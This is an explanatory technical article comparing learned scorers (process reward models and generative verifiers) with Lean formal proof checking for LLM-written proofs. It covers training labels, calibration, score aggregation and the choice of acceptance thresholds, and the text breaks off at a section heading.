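# Learned plausibility scores and formal proof checking for mathematical proofs written by language models

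## What a plausibility score says and what a formal check says

A mathematical proof is a chain of statements, each of which follows from definitions, known results or earlier statements in the proof. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and some of these are long and difficult. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking such proofs step by step as a growing bottleneck. A program can check the final number in a calculation exercise against an answer key, but it can't check a proof this way, because a proof ends in the statement it set out to prove whether or not the steps before it are correct.

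There are two substitutes for an expert reader. A learned model, called a scorer, can read the prose and estimate how likely the proof, or one step of it, is to be correct. The number or verdict it produces is a plausibility score. A person or a model can also rewrite the argument in a formal language so that a small program can check every inference mechanically. The program's acceptance or rejection is a formal check. It applies to the formal text, and to the prose only as far as the translation is faithful.

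### A wrong proof of a true theorem

Take the claim that the sum of two odd integers is even. An integer is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k, and even if it equals 2k for some integer k. Here is an attempt at a proof:

> Let m and n be odd. Then m = 2k + 1 and n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Hence m + n = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even.

The claim is true and the algebra is right, but the proof is wrong. Writing k for both numbers assumes that m and n are equal, so the argument covers 3 + 3 and 7 + 7 but not 3 + 5. Students make this mistake often enough that Bethel University's *Common Errors In Proofs* lists it. In its example, about remainders on division by 3, the reused letter forces the second number to be exactly one more than the first. Using a second letter fixes the proof. If m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, then m + n = 2(a + b + 1).

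### What the scorer's number means

Scorers come in three main forms. A process reward model judges each step of a solution rather than only its final answer, usually with a number between 0 and 1. For the attempt above, a good one would give the first sentence a high number and the second a low one. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The one that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained reads a theorem and the numbered steps of a proof, labels each step correct or incorrect after reasoning about them, and ends with a verdict on the whole proof. It also judges steps, so the first two names overlap. The third form is a general-purpose model simply prompted to grade proofs.

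A model trained to score proofs can be less accurate than one that is only prompted to do so. On human-graded proofs of olympiad problems, Claude Fable 5.1, a prompted commercial model, reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, while a much smaller verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had trained on their own data reached 66.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected.

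Some scorers produce the plausibility score directly from an extra output layer, called a "value head", while others write a grade as text. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model writes a whole number from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the five possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model gives a probability of 0.4 to a 3 and 0.6 to a 4, the score is 3.6. A reader cannot tell from a score of 3.6 how often proofs with that score are correct.

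Scores between 0 and 1 look more like probabilities, but they can be read that way only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the proofs or steps scored 0.9 succeed. For process reward models, *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that a given language model, continuing from that point, reaches a correct final answer. Leading process reward models often overestimated this probability.

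Part of the problem is in the training examples. A common way to label a step is to let a model continue from it N times and count the K continuations that succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that K/N is only a sampled estimate of the true probability, and that a single number doesn't show how reliable the estimate is, since 3 successes in 4 attempts and 75 in 100 both give 0.75. It proposes a model that predicts a whole distribution, with one parameter for the estimate and another for how much to trust it.

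If a model continues the odd-numbers proof from its faulty second sentence, it will reach "m + n is even" nearly every time, because the problem states that conclusion. A label based on reaching the right conclusion would therefore give the faulty step a very high score. Something similar happens on problems with numerical answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests process reward models on solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Every open model in the comparison, apart from the two released with the paper, caught fewer than half of these solutions. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how well current scorers do. But a better model trained on the same target would still have this problem, because the target is whether a solution will reach the right conclusion, not whether each step is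 valid.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, that is, software in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language for mechanical checking. Its main library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, already contains the notions of odd and even. The odd-numbers theorem with a short correct proof looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
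    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b + 1
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement that if the integers m and n are both odd (hypotheses `hm` and `hn`), then m + n is even. The rest is the proof, a list of Lean commands called tactics.

In Mathlib, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity* displays it, `Odd m` abbreviates "there exists k such that m = 2 * k + 1". The first `obtain` line unpacks that claim for m. It produces an integer, here named a, and a fact `ha` that m = 2a + 1. The integer a is a witness, a particular value that makes the "there exists" claim true. The second `obtain` line produces a separate witness b for n. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the proof has to supply an r, and `use a + b + 1` supplies it. The `rw` line replaces m and n by their expressions in a and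 b, which leaves an identity for `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, to prove:

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = (a + b + 1) + (a + b + 1).

If the flawed argument is written in the same way, with k in both `obtain` lines and `use 2 * k + 1`, Lean permits the repeated letter but does not merge the two integers. The new k hides the old one, which Lean then displays with a dagger. After the rewriting, `ring` has to prove an equation that holds only if the two integers are equal. No hypothesis establishes that, so the proof fails. *Parity and divisibility*, a chapter of an introductory course in Lean, explains that the variable inside a "there exists" statement has no meaning outside it, so the same letter in two such statements need not stand for the same number. A human reader has to notice the reused k to catch the error, whereas Lean's treatment of witnesses rules the step out automatically.

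Tactics such as `ring` are complex programs and may contain bugs. However, each tactic produces a fully detailed proof in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logic and check them.

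Lean deliberately allows an author who cannot yet prove a step to write `sorry` in its place, and the file still compiles, with a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which, according to the Lean documentation, "can be used to prove anything". A file can therefore compile without proving its theorem, but a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on shows whether its proof uses `sorry`.

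If there is no such gap, acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to the Lean manual, the check is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement corresponds to the intended informal one. If a translator had written `Even (m + m)` by mistake, the kernel would accept a proof of that too.

### Three questions for a verdict

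The question "Is this proof correct?" can mean at least three things: whether the theorem is true, whether the written argument is valid, or which of several attempts is best or deserves a reward in training.

A formal check gives the strongest assurance available that a theorem is true: if the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false. The script with two k's failed, for example, even though its theorem is true. Showing that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation. A plausibility score bears on a theorem's truth only indirectly, because a valid proof implies a true theorem. It would be a mistake to treat a low score for the flawed odd-numbers proof as evidence against the theorem.

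The validity of the written argument is a separate matter, and here the formal check can be quite beside the point. Chapov (2024), in *Lean for Discrete mathematics proofs*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, asked for help with formalizing elementary facts, the sum of two odd numbers among them. Another user replied that Lean's own search closes the goal in one line:

```lean
exact Odd.add_odd hm hn
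```

The line cites the theorem from Mathlib, so the kernel accepts it whatever the prose proof contains, even if that proof is the flawed one above. This was no use to Chapov, who wanted to translate what a student would write on paper and so needed every step. Even a step-by-step translation can mislead, because a capable translator may notice the double k, write a and b instead, and give the kernel a sound proof of which the student wrote only half. For a formal check to certify the prose, the translation must preserve the steps, including any mistakes. A scorer has the advantage of reading the prose itself, but it still returns only an estimate.

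Choosing among attempts doesn't require calibrated scores, because only their order matters. Suppose a scorer gives 0.99 to the repaired odd-numbers proof and 0.97 to the flawed one. The 0.97 is a terrible estimate of the probability that the flawed proof is correct, but choosing the higher score still selects the right proof. *Know What You Don't Know* makes the general point that any order-preserving transformation of the true success probability gives the same ranking, however badly calibrated the resulting scores are.

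The kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) note in *FormalRewardBench* that an attempt that fails at its last step earns the same zero as a hopeless one, so a model in training learns nothing from coming close. For this reason, they want scorers even where Lean can check the proofs.

Ulusan and colleagues also built 250 pairs of Lean proofs, one correct and one with a deliberate error, and asked models to score each proof separately. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. Some of the flawed proofs included comments defending the faulty reasoning, to test whether a scorer responds to the explanation or to the proof. For four of the five kinds of error, they had used Lean to confirm which proof was correct. So there is little reason to prefer a score to Lean's kernel for finished formal proofs,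 and the case for scoring rests on unfinished proofs and proofs written in prose.

### Two rates of acceptance

A scorer used to accept or reject proofs can make two kinds of error: rejecting a correct proof and accepting an incorrect one. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of correct proofs that the scorer accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, because a scorer that accepts every proof has T = 1 but also F = 1.

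Figures from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues show how lopsided the pair can be. They trained one verifier on PRM800K, an older collection of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of short solutions, and ran it on the human-graded olympiad proofs. It accepted about 79% of them, although graders had marked only about 30% as correct. Its balanced accuracy was 57%. Those three numbers fix the two rates approximately:

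$$0.3\,T + 0.7\,F = 0.79, \qquad \frac{T + (1 - F)}{2} = 0.57.$$

The solution is T ≈ 0.89 and F ≈ 0.75, so the verifier passed nearly nine in ten correct proofs but also about three in four incorrect ones.

A formal check errs in the opposite direction. If the formal statement is faithful and the proof has no gaps, the check is very unlikely to accept a false theorem unless the kernel has a bug. But sound arguments often fail, because the kernel has no access to what the author meant. In the correct Lean proof above, the `rw` line replaces m by 2a + 1. If there were a left arrow before `ha`, Lean would instead look for 2a + 1 in the goal, fail to find it, and stop with an error, even though the informal argument would still be correct.

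Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how common this is. A model wrote prose proofs with a line of Lean for each step, without seeing Lean's error messages. Another model call then repaired or discarded proofs that had failed only because of syntax errors. The researchers gave 100 of the remaining proofs to Claude Opus 5, which judged the prose without seeing the labels. It returned a usable answer for 99 proofs, 47 of which were labelled "incorrect", and it found no mathematical error in 20 of those 47.

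When the classifier attributed a failure to a problem in the formalization, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or a tactic used for something it cannot do, Claude Opus 5 judged the failing step sound in 77% to 93% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. Such failures made up more than a third of all the incorrect attempts. A translator that could use the error messages to try again would presumably fail on fewer good proofs. The judge in this audit was also a prompted model, and therefore a scorer, so any errors it missed would make Lean's rejections look mistaken more often than they were.

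## Training a model to score proof steps

A process reward model learns from solutions that have a label on every step, y = 1 for correct and y = 0 for incorrect. The usual training method adjusts the model's scores r, which lie between 0 and 1, to make this sum over the n steps of a solution small:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\bigr].$$

Correct steps with low scores and incorrect steps with high scores add a lot to the sum. Mathematical validity enters the formula only through the labels. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but if the labels consistently mark one kind of incorrect step as correct, the model learns to give such steps high scores. The quality of the labels therefore limits the quality of the scorer, and getting good labels is the main problem in building one.

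### Human labels

The first large collection of step labels came from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems with short final answers. The readers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers gave them the right final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

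For most of the collection, readers stopped at the first negative step. On the odd-numbers proof, a reader would mark the first sentence positive, mark the second negative because it reuses k, and leave the third unlabeled. Stopping there saves work, and deciding whether a solution is correct only requires looking for its first mistake.

Because human labels are expensive, the researchers showed people only solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best current scorer rated highly. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation that used a large scorer instead of human readers, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. However, it requires an answer key to identify the wrong solutions, which proofs don't have.

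Human readers also disagree about labels. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. ProcessBench, a later human-labelled benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed too much. Most of these solutions were short. Long proofs need readers with more training, who are scarcer.

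### Labels from sampled continuations

An answer key can also replace the reader altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right final answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution from that step N times, and the j-th continuation ends in an answer a_j. If a* is the known right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

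$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ with } a_j = a^*}{N}.$$

The researchers used N = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions without any human step labels, and trained on the hard labels. To check the method, they labelled 160 steps by hand. With N = 4 and a large completer, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time.

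Raising N further made the hard labels worse. If the completer reaches the right answer from a flawed step one time in ten, by luck or by correcting the error, the hard label marks the step as correct with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for N = 4, 57% for N = 8 and over 99% for N = 64. A sound step in a hard problem gets the same labels at the same rates if the completer also succeeds from it one time in ten. Neither hard nor soft labels can distinguish the two steps at any N, because both measure the completer's chance of success.

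Later work on this method has tried to reduce the noise in the labels. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the misjudged steps mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes the labels as highly sensitive to the choice of that model.

The source of the training labels can have a large effect on the finished scorer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares scorers trained on labels from different sources and tested on ProcessBench. The test score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer can't do well by passing everything. F1 was 28.9 after training on the published Math-Shepherd data, 40.1 with 860,000 newly made examples with continuation labels, 46.5 when a prompted language model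 labelled those same examples, and 56.5 with about 264,000 examples from PRM800K. On the subset with the hardest problems, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in only 4% of faulty solutions.

These results are for problems with numerical answers. The method does not work for proofs. As with the odd-numbers proof, a continuation reaches the stated conclusion whether or not the steps are valid, so nearly every step gets the label 1. Someone could instead judge whether each continued proof is valid, but that requires the reliable judge of proofs that the training was supposed to produce.

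A prompted language model can label proof steps without an answer key, but a scorer trained on these labels mostly learns to imitate that model, including its tendency to miss certain kinds of errors.

### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can also label steps without an answer key. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) labeled steps using the place where the Lean compiler first reported an error, but the scorer it trained judged translations into Lean, not prose proofs. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a scorer for ordinary prose. Their method, FoVer, uses Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

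Their own example shows how a step gets its label. The given facts are A → B, B → C, and A, and the goal is to derive C. A model writes two steps:

1. From A → B and A, infer B.
2. From B and A → B, infer C.

Z3 searches for a case where a step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step is correct, but step 2 is incorrect because its premises hold and its conclusion fails when A and B are true and C is false. C follows from the given facts only through B → C, which step 2 does not use. Labeling steps by the final answer would very likely mark step 2 correct, since the answer is right.

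FoVer produced 40,000 labelled steps, half from logic puzzles and half from Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems. Half of all the steps were incorrect. Kamoi and colleagues then tested whether training a scorer only on this symbolic text makes it better at judging prose. On ProcessBench, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Training raised this rate from 75.9% to 85.8% for a scorer built on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 67.4% to 77.3% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. So training on formal labels also helps a model judge prose, at least for short solutions.

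Some of the formal tools' strictness also carries over to the FoVer model. In one solution, a step harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while finding an integer. The untrained model scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer model scored it 0.68. The step is literally false, so a formal tool would reject it, but few human graders would. FoVer also works only where Z3 or Isabelle can easily check the steps, and its training set contains no open-ended proofs.

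### Pairing each sentence with a line of Lean

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built LeanPRM to label prose proofs directly. They began with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements in Lean, so only the proofs had to be translated. Most of the theorems came from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook.

In the first stage, a Claude model reads the statement and writes a proof as a list of steps. Each step has a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean tactic that carries it out. The sentences must form a complete proof that is readable without the code. The model gets one attempt and sees no compiler messages, because it would use them to repair its mistakes or would give up, and the researchers wanted to keep the mistakes. The researchers don't ask the model to make errors, so its errors are the kind it makes in real attempts at a proof.

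Lean then compiles the formal proof. If it compiles, every sentence is labelled correct. Otherwise the sentences before the first failing tactic are labelled correct, and the failing one and all later ones incorrect. One of the published examples shows what this does in practice. The theorem states that for every exponent k ≥ 2 and every bound N there is a number n > N that divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The attempt has five steps:

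| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix an arbitrary bound N. | correct |
| 2 | Try n = 1. | correct |
| 3 | Split the goal into "1 > N" and the divisibility claim. | correct |
| 4 | Try to show 1 > N by direct evaluation. | incorrect |
| 5 | The sum for n = 1 is 1, and 1 divides 1. | incorrect |

The argument goes wrong in step 2, because n = 1 can't exceed an arbitrary bound. But Lean accepts any proposed witness, so the proof doesn't fail until step 4, which has to show that the witness works. Step 5 is true and is labelled incorrect only because it comes after a failure. The first "incorrect" label therefore marks where the formal proof failed, which may be later than where the argument went wrong.

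A tactic can also fail when the mathematics is correct. Another published attempt concerns the theorem that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. Its third step uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line cites the library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept.

The second stage, another model call, is meant to catch such cases. The model reads the theorem, the steps and the compiler's output. If the proof compiled, the model checks that the prose and the Lean describe the same argument. If the proof failed only because of syntax, such as a missing parenthesis or a renamed identifier, the model gets one chance to fix the line without changing the mathematics. Proofs with ill-posed statements, or with prose that doesn't match the Lean, are discarded. Every remaining failure goes into one of ten classes. Six are for mathematical errors,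 including unjustified assumptions, wrong witnesses and missing cases. The other four are for formalization errors, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. The step about 2^d − 1 went into one of these, "theorem misapplication".

The finished corpus contains only proofs whose steps are all labelled correct or whose first failing step is in a mathematical class. It has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. No human labelled any of the proofs.

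A scorer could take shortcuts on this data. About 94% of the Lean-Workbook proofs are correct and about 75% of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, so a model could do quite well by recognising the kind of problem. To prevent this, the researchers repeated examples of the rarer verdict within each source until the two verdicts were balanced. Some incorrect proofs also contain wording that reveals the error. A filter removed those whose failing step used words such as "unjustified" or "invalid", but it relies on a list of phrases, so step 4 in the table is still in the training data even though its full text describes the step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". Learning to look for such wording would not help a scorer on incorrect proofs that are written confidently.

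### The reward and the comparison with PRM800K

The scorer trained on this corpus is a generative verifier, trained with reinforcement learning instead of the loss given at the start of this section. For each proof, the model writes eight responses. A formula assigns each response a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Let R_c be the share of truly correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of truly incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. "Truly" here means according to the corpus. For a proof with an error, the reward is

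$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a correct proof, the product R_c R_i is replaced by 1 if every step is labelled correct and by 0 if not. An unreadable answer, or a verdict that contradicts the step labels, earns nothing.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues work through a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, and its overall verdict of "incorrect" is right, so

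$$r = 0.7 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.$$

Multiplying the two shares keeps the reward low when the verifier gives every step the same label. On this proof, labeling every step correct earns 0, and labeling every step incorrect earns 0.3. Flagging one step too early, from step 4 on, gives R_c = 3/4 and R_i = 1, for a reward of 0.825. An early flag lowers the reward less than a late one here because the proof has more correct steps than incorrect ones. When the error comes near the beginning, a late flag lowers the reward less.

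To compare these labels with human ones, the researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and on PRM800K, with the same recipe and 500 updates each. They converted PRM800K to the same format first. Means over three runs were:

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, proofs with every step label right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
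| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, first errors located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 theorems held out from the corpus. The 14-point lead there is the weakest evidence in the table, because the test proofs come from the same pipeline and the same family of models as the training proofs, and their labels follow the same conventions. The 9.4-point lead on IMO-GradingBench is more convincing, because that benchmark contains the human-graded olympiad proofs from the previous section, which were graded without Lean or the pipeline. This lead shows that the model learned something about proofs beyond how to predict Lean's output.

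The two training sets differ in more than their labels, so the table doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs. The researchers did not train a verifier on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a prompted model, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the kind of text. They did rule out training in problem solving as an explanation. The same model, trained to solve problems with a reward for the right final answer, scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, no better than the untrained model.

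Training on PRM800K gives a ProcessBench score about 8 points higher than training on LeanPRM, which barely improves on the untrained model. One reason is that the short solutions in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap arises because LeanPRM and ProcessBench define errors differently. In LeanPRM, the first unjustified step is marked as the error, while in ProcessBench a missing justification counts only if it affects the validity of the solution. If they are right, the verifier trained on LeanPRM should often flag an earlier step than the ProcessBench annotators did. At three successive points in a longer training run, it did so 158, 236 and 379 times. But the training data changed after the first of these points, and nobody has checked whether the steps flagged early lack a justification.

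### How far Lean settles the labels

The audit described in the previous section came from this project and used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The judge disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, the judge checked individual flagged steps, 30 from each of six classes. It found 77% to 93% of the steps sound in the four formalization-side classes, so the researchers dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of those four.

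The other two classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, were the largest mathematical ones and stayed in the corpus. The judge found 13 of 30 steps sound in each. Based on their shares of the unfiltered pool, these two classes make up about half of the failures that the filter keeps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of the sound steps had a Lean line that failed for formal reasons, and the second model then misclassified them as mathematical errors.

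With only 30 steps per class, the true share of sound steps could be from about 25% to 60%. If 43% held for all 4,264 incorrect proofs, the first "incorrect" label would fall on a sound step in about 1,800 of them. This extrapolation is uncertain because nobody audited the other four mathematical classes, and the judge may have been too lenient with proofs by models from its own family. The same kind of error occurs in a different system, a checker described in *LeanSide* (2026) that translates prose proofs into Lean. Of 56 proofs that human experts graded as fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error.

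"Grounded in Lean" therefore means different things for the two labels. A proof labelled correct has a formal version that Lean accepted, and a model has confirmed that the prose matches it. This is strong but imperfect evidence, because the researchers didn't screen the generated Lean for `sorry`. A later search found one proof in the training data that contained it and was labelled correct.

For a proof labelled incorrect, Lean establishes only that a particular line of code failed. The second model judges whether the mathematics failed, and a convention determines the labels on all later steps. This convention can produce odd labels. For example, one attempt proves a useful inequality, introduces S as a name for a sum, and then stops. The step that introduces S is labelled incorrect because it is the last step of an unfinished proof.

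A scorer trained on such labels will tend to err towards rejection. Its examples of correct proofs are reliable, but its incorrect examples include many sound steps, so its true acceptance rate will probably be lower. That may be tolerable when proofs are plentiful and a false acceptance would do serious harm. The scorer's rejection of a step is also less reliable than a formal check, even though Lean was used to make the training data.

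### From step scores to a score for the proof

A process reward model returns one number per step, and accepting or ranking whole proofs requires a single number. The two common rules are to multiply the step scores and to take the smallest. They can disagree badly. For a proof of twenty steps that each score 0.98,

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67, \qquad \min(0.98, \dots, 0.98) = 0.98.$$

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying its step scores, and defined the result as the probability that every step is correct. The product equals that probability if each score is the calibrated probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. If each score is a separate probability for its own step, multiplying them assumes that errors in different steps are independent. They usually aren't, since a misread definition causes errors wherever the proof uses it. Without assuming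 independence, if each of twenty steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the probability that the whole proof is correct can be anywhere from 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.60 to 0.98.

The minimum rule, which Wang and colleagues and Kamoi and colleagues both used, gives the upper limit. Using it to estimate the probability that a proof is correct means assuming that the other steps add no risk beyond that of the weakest one, which is usually too optimistic for a long proof. Ranking proofs with it requires only that the scorer can recognise a bad step.

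Multiplying the step scores penalises longer proofs. If every step scores 0.98, a five-step proof gets 0.90 and a fifty-step proof gets 0.36. Part of this penalty is justified, because a longer proof has more places to go wrong, but part of it depends only on how the text was divided into steps. If someone splits every step of a twenty-step proof in two and the scorer also gives each half 0.98, the product falls from 0.67 to 0.45 and the minimum stays at 0.98, though the mathematics hasn't changed.

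Choosing between the product and the minimum can also reverse a ranking. A three-step proof with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75 ranks above the twenty-step proof by product (about 0.74 against 0.67) but below it by minimum (0.75 against 0.98). Small calibration errors can accumulate over many steps and make the product unreliable, while a single badly misjudged step is enough to distort the minimum.

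Choosing between the product and the minimum made little difference on short solutions. Lightman and colleagues used each rule to pick one of 1,860 solutions per problem, and the pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The experiment tested only how well the rules rank solutions to problems with final answers. With a fixed acceptance threshold, such as 0.9, the twenty-step proof passes under the minimum but fails under the product.

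Neither rule helps if the scorer isn't evaluating the steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, which states the answer. In those cases, the minimum over all steps was in effect a score for the answer. The last line of a flawed proof of a true theorem is true, so a model that scores proofs this way would find no error there.

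## Measuring the scorer's errors and setting the acceptance rule

A threshold of 0.9 means little until someone has counted how many incorrect proofs pass it. The procedure for finding out has four steps:

1. Collect proofs from the source that the scorer will have to judge, which means the same model working on the same kind of problem.
2. Have experts label each proof correct or incorrect without seeing the scorer's verdict.
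3. Run the scorer several times on each proof, and estimate the true acceptance rate T and the false acceptance rate F at each possible threshold.
4. Choose the threshold and the number of runs that keep wrong acceptances rare enough for the purpose.

F depends on which model wrote the proofs, so reusing a public set of graded proofs is not a safe substitute for the first step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three models check olympiad proofs written by the same three models. All three caught errors most easily in the proofs of the weakest one, Claude Sonnet 4. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a more extreme case in which F rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the responses got stronger. A rate measured on an older model's proofs may therefore be far too low for a newer model.

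### From error rates to precision

Someone who relies on accepted proofs needs to know the precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. It depends on T and F, but also on the base rate π, the share of correct proofs among all those submitted. Out of n submitted proofs, πn are correct, and the scorer accepts Tπn of them. The other (1 − π)n are incorrect, and it accepts F(1 − π)n of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances gives

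$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct, a scorer with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 accepts 270 correct proofs and 70 incorrect ones, so its precision is 79%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 18 correct proofs and 98 incorrect ones, and its precision falls to 16%. Low base rates are common on hard problems. Only 4 of the 72 proofs by Claude Sonnet 4 in Hard2Verify were entirely correct, and at that base rate the same scorer would have a precision of 35%.

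The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{T}{F}.$$

Accepting a proof multiplies the odds that it is correct by T/F, where T is the fraction of correct proofs the scorer accepts and F is the fraction of incorrect proofs it accepts. Since T can't be more than 1, a large improvement requires a small F. For 99% of accepted proofs to be correct when T = 0.9, F can be at most about 0.4% if 30% of all the proofs scored are correct (π = 0.3), and about 0.02% if 2% are correct (π = 0.02).

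The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K is a published example of how little acceptance can mean. On the human-graded olympiad proofs of IMO-GradingBench, its rates were T ≈ 0.89 and F ≈ 0.75, as calculated in the first section. With about 30% of the proofs correct and about 79% accepted, its precision is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.89}{0.79}\approx 0.34.$$

This figure is calculated from rounded numbers and isn't reported by the researchers, but they did run a related test. For each of the 30 problems, they drew 16 proofs and picked one at random from those the verifier accepted. The pick was correct 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice among all the proofs. The measured gain was therefore less than one point, while the formula predicts about four. The gap is probably due to differences in difficulty between problems. When all 16 proofs of a problem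 are wrong, or nearly all are right, choosing among them can't help much. With the verifier trained on LeanPRM, the pick was correct 35.9% of the time.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. The rates in this table are invented, but the precision follows from the formula:

| Threshold | T | F | Precision at π = 0.3 | Precision at π = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 67% | 9% |
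| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 96% | 55% |

The strictest threshold rejects 40% of the correct proofs. That matters a lot to a student waiting for a grade, but much less to someone who can have a model write more attempts. On average, it takes 1/(πT) submissions to get one correct proof accepted. With π = 0.3, going from the middle threshold to the strictest one raises this average from 3.7 to 5.6 but cuts the share of wrong proofs among those accepted from 21% to 4%, which is well worth the extra submissions.

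The proofs used to choose the threshold shouldn't also be used to report F. When many thresholds are compared on the same sample, the one that looks best is partly lucky, so its F on that sample will be too low. Choosing the threshold on one half of the labelled proofs and measuring F on the other half avoids this.

Many prompted models return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. Running such a model k times gives a threshold m, the minimum number of runs that must accept the proof. A majority vote sets m just above k/2, and the strictest rule sets m = k.

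### How many proofs to label

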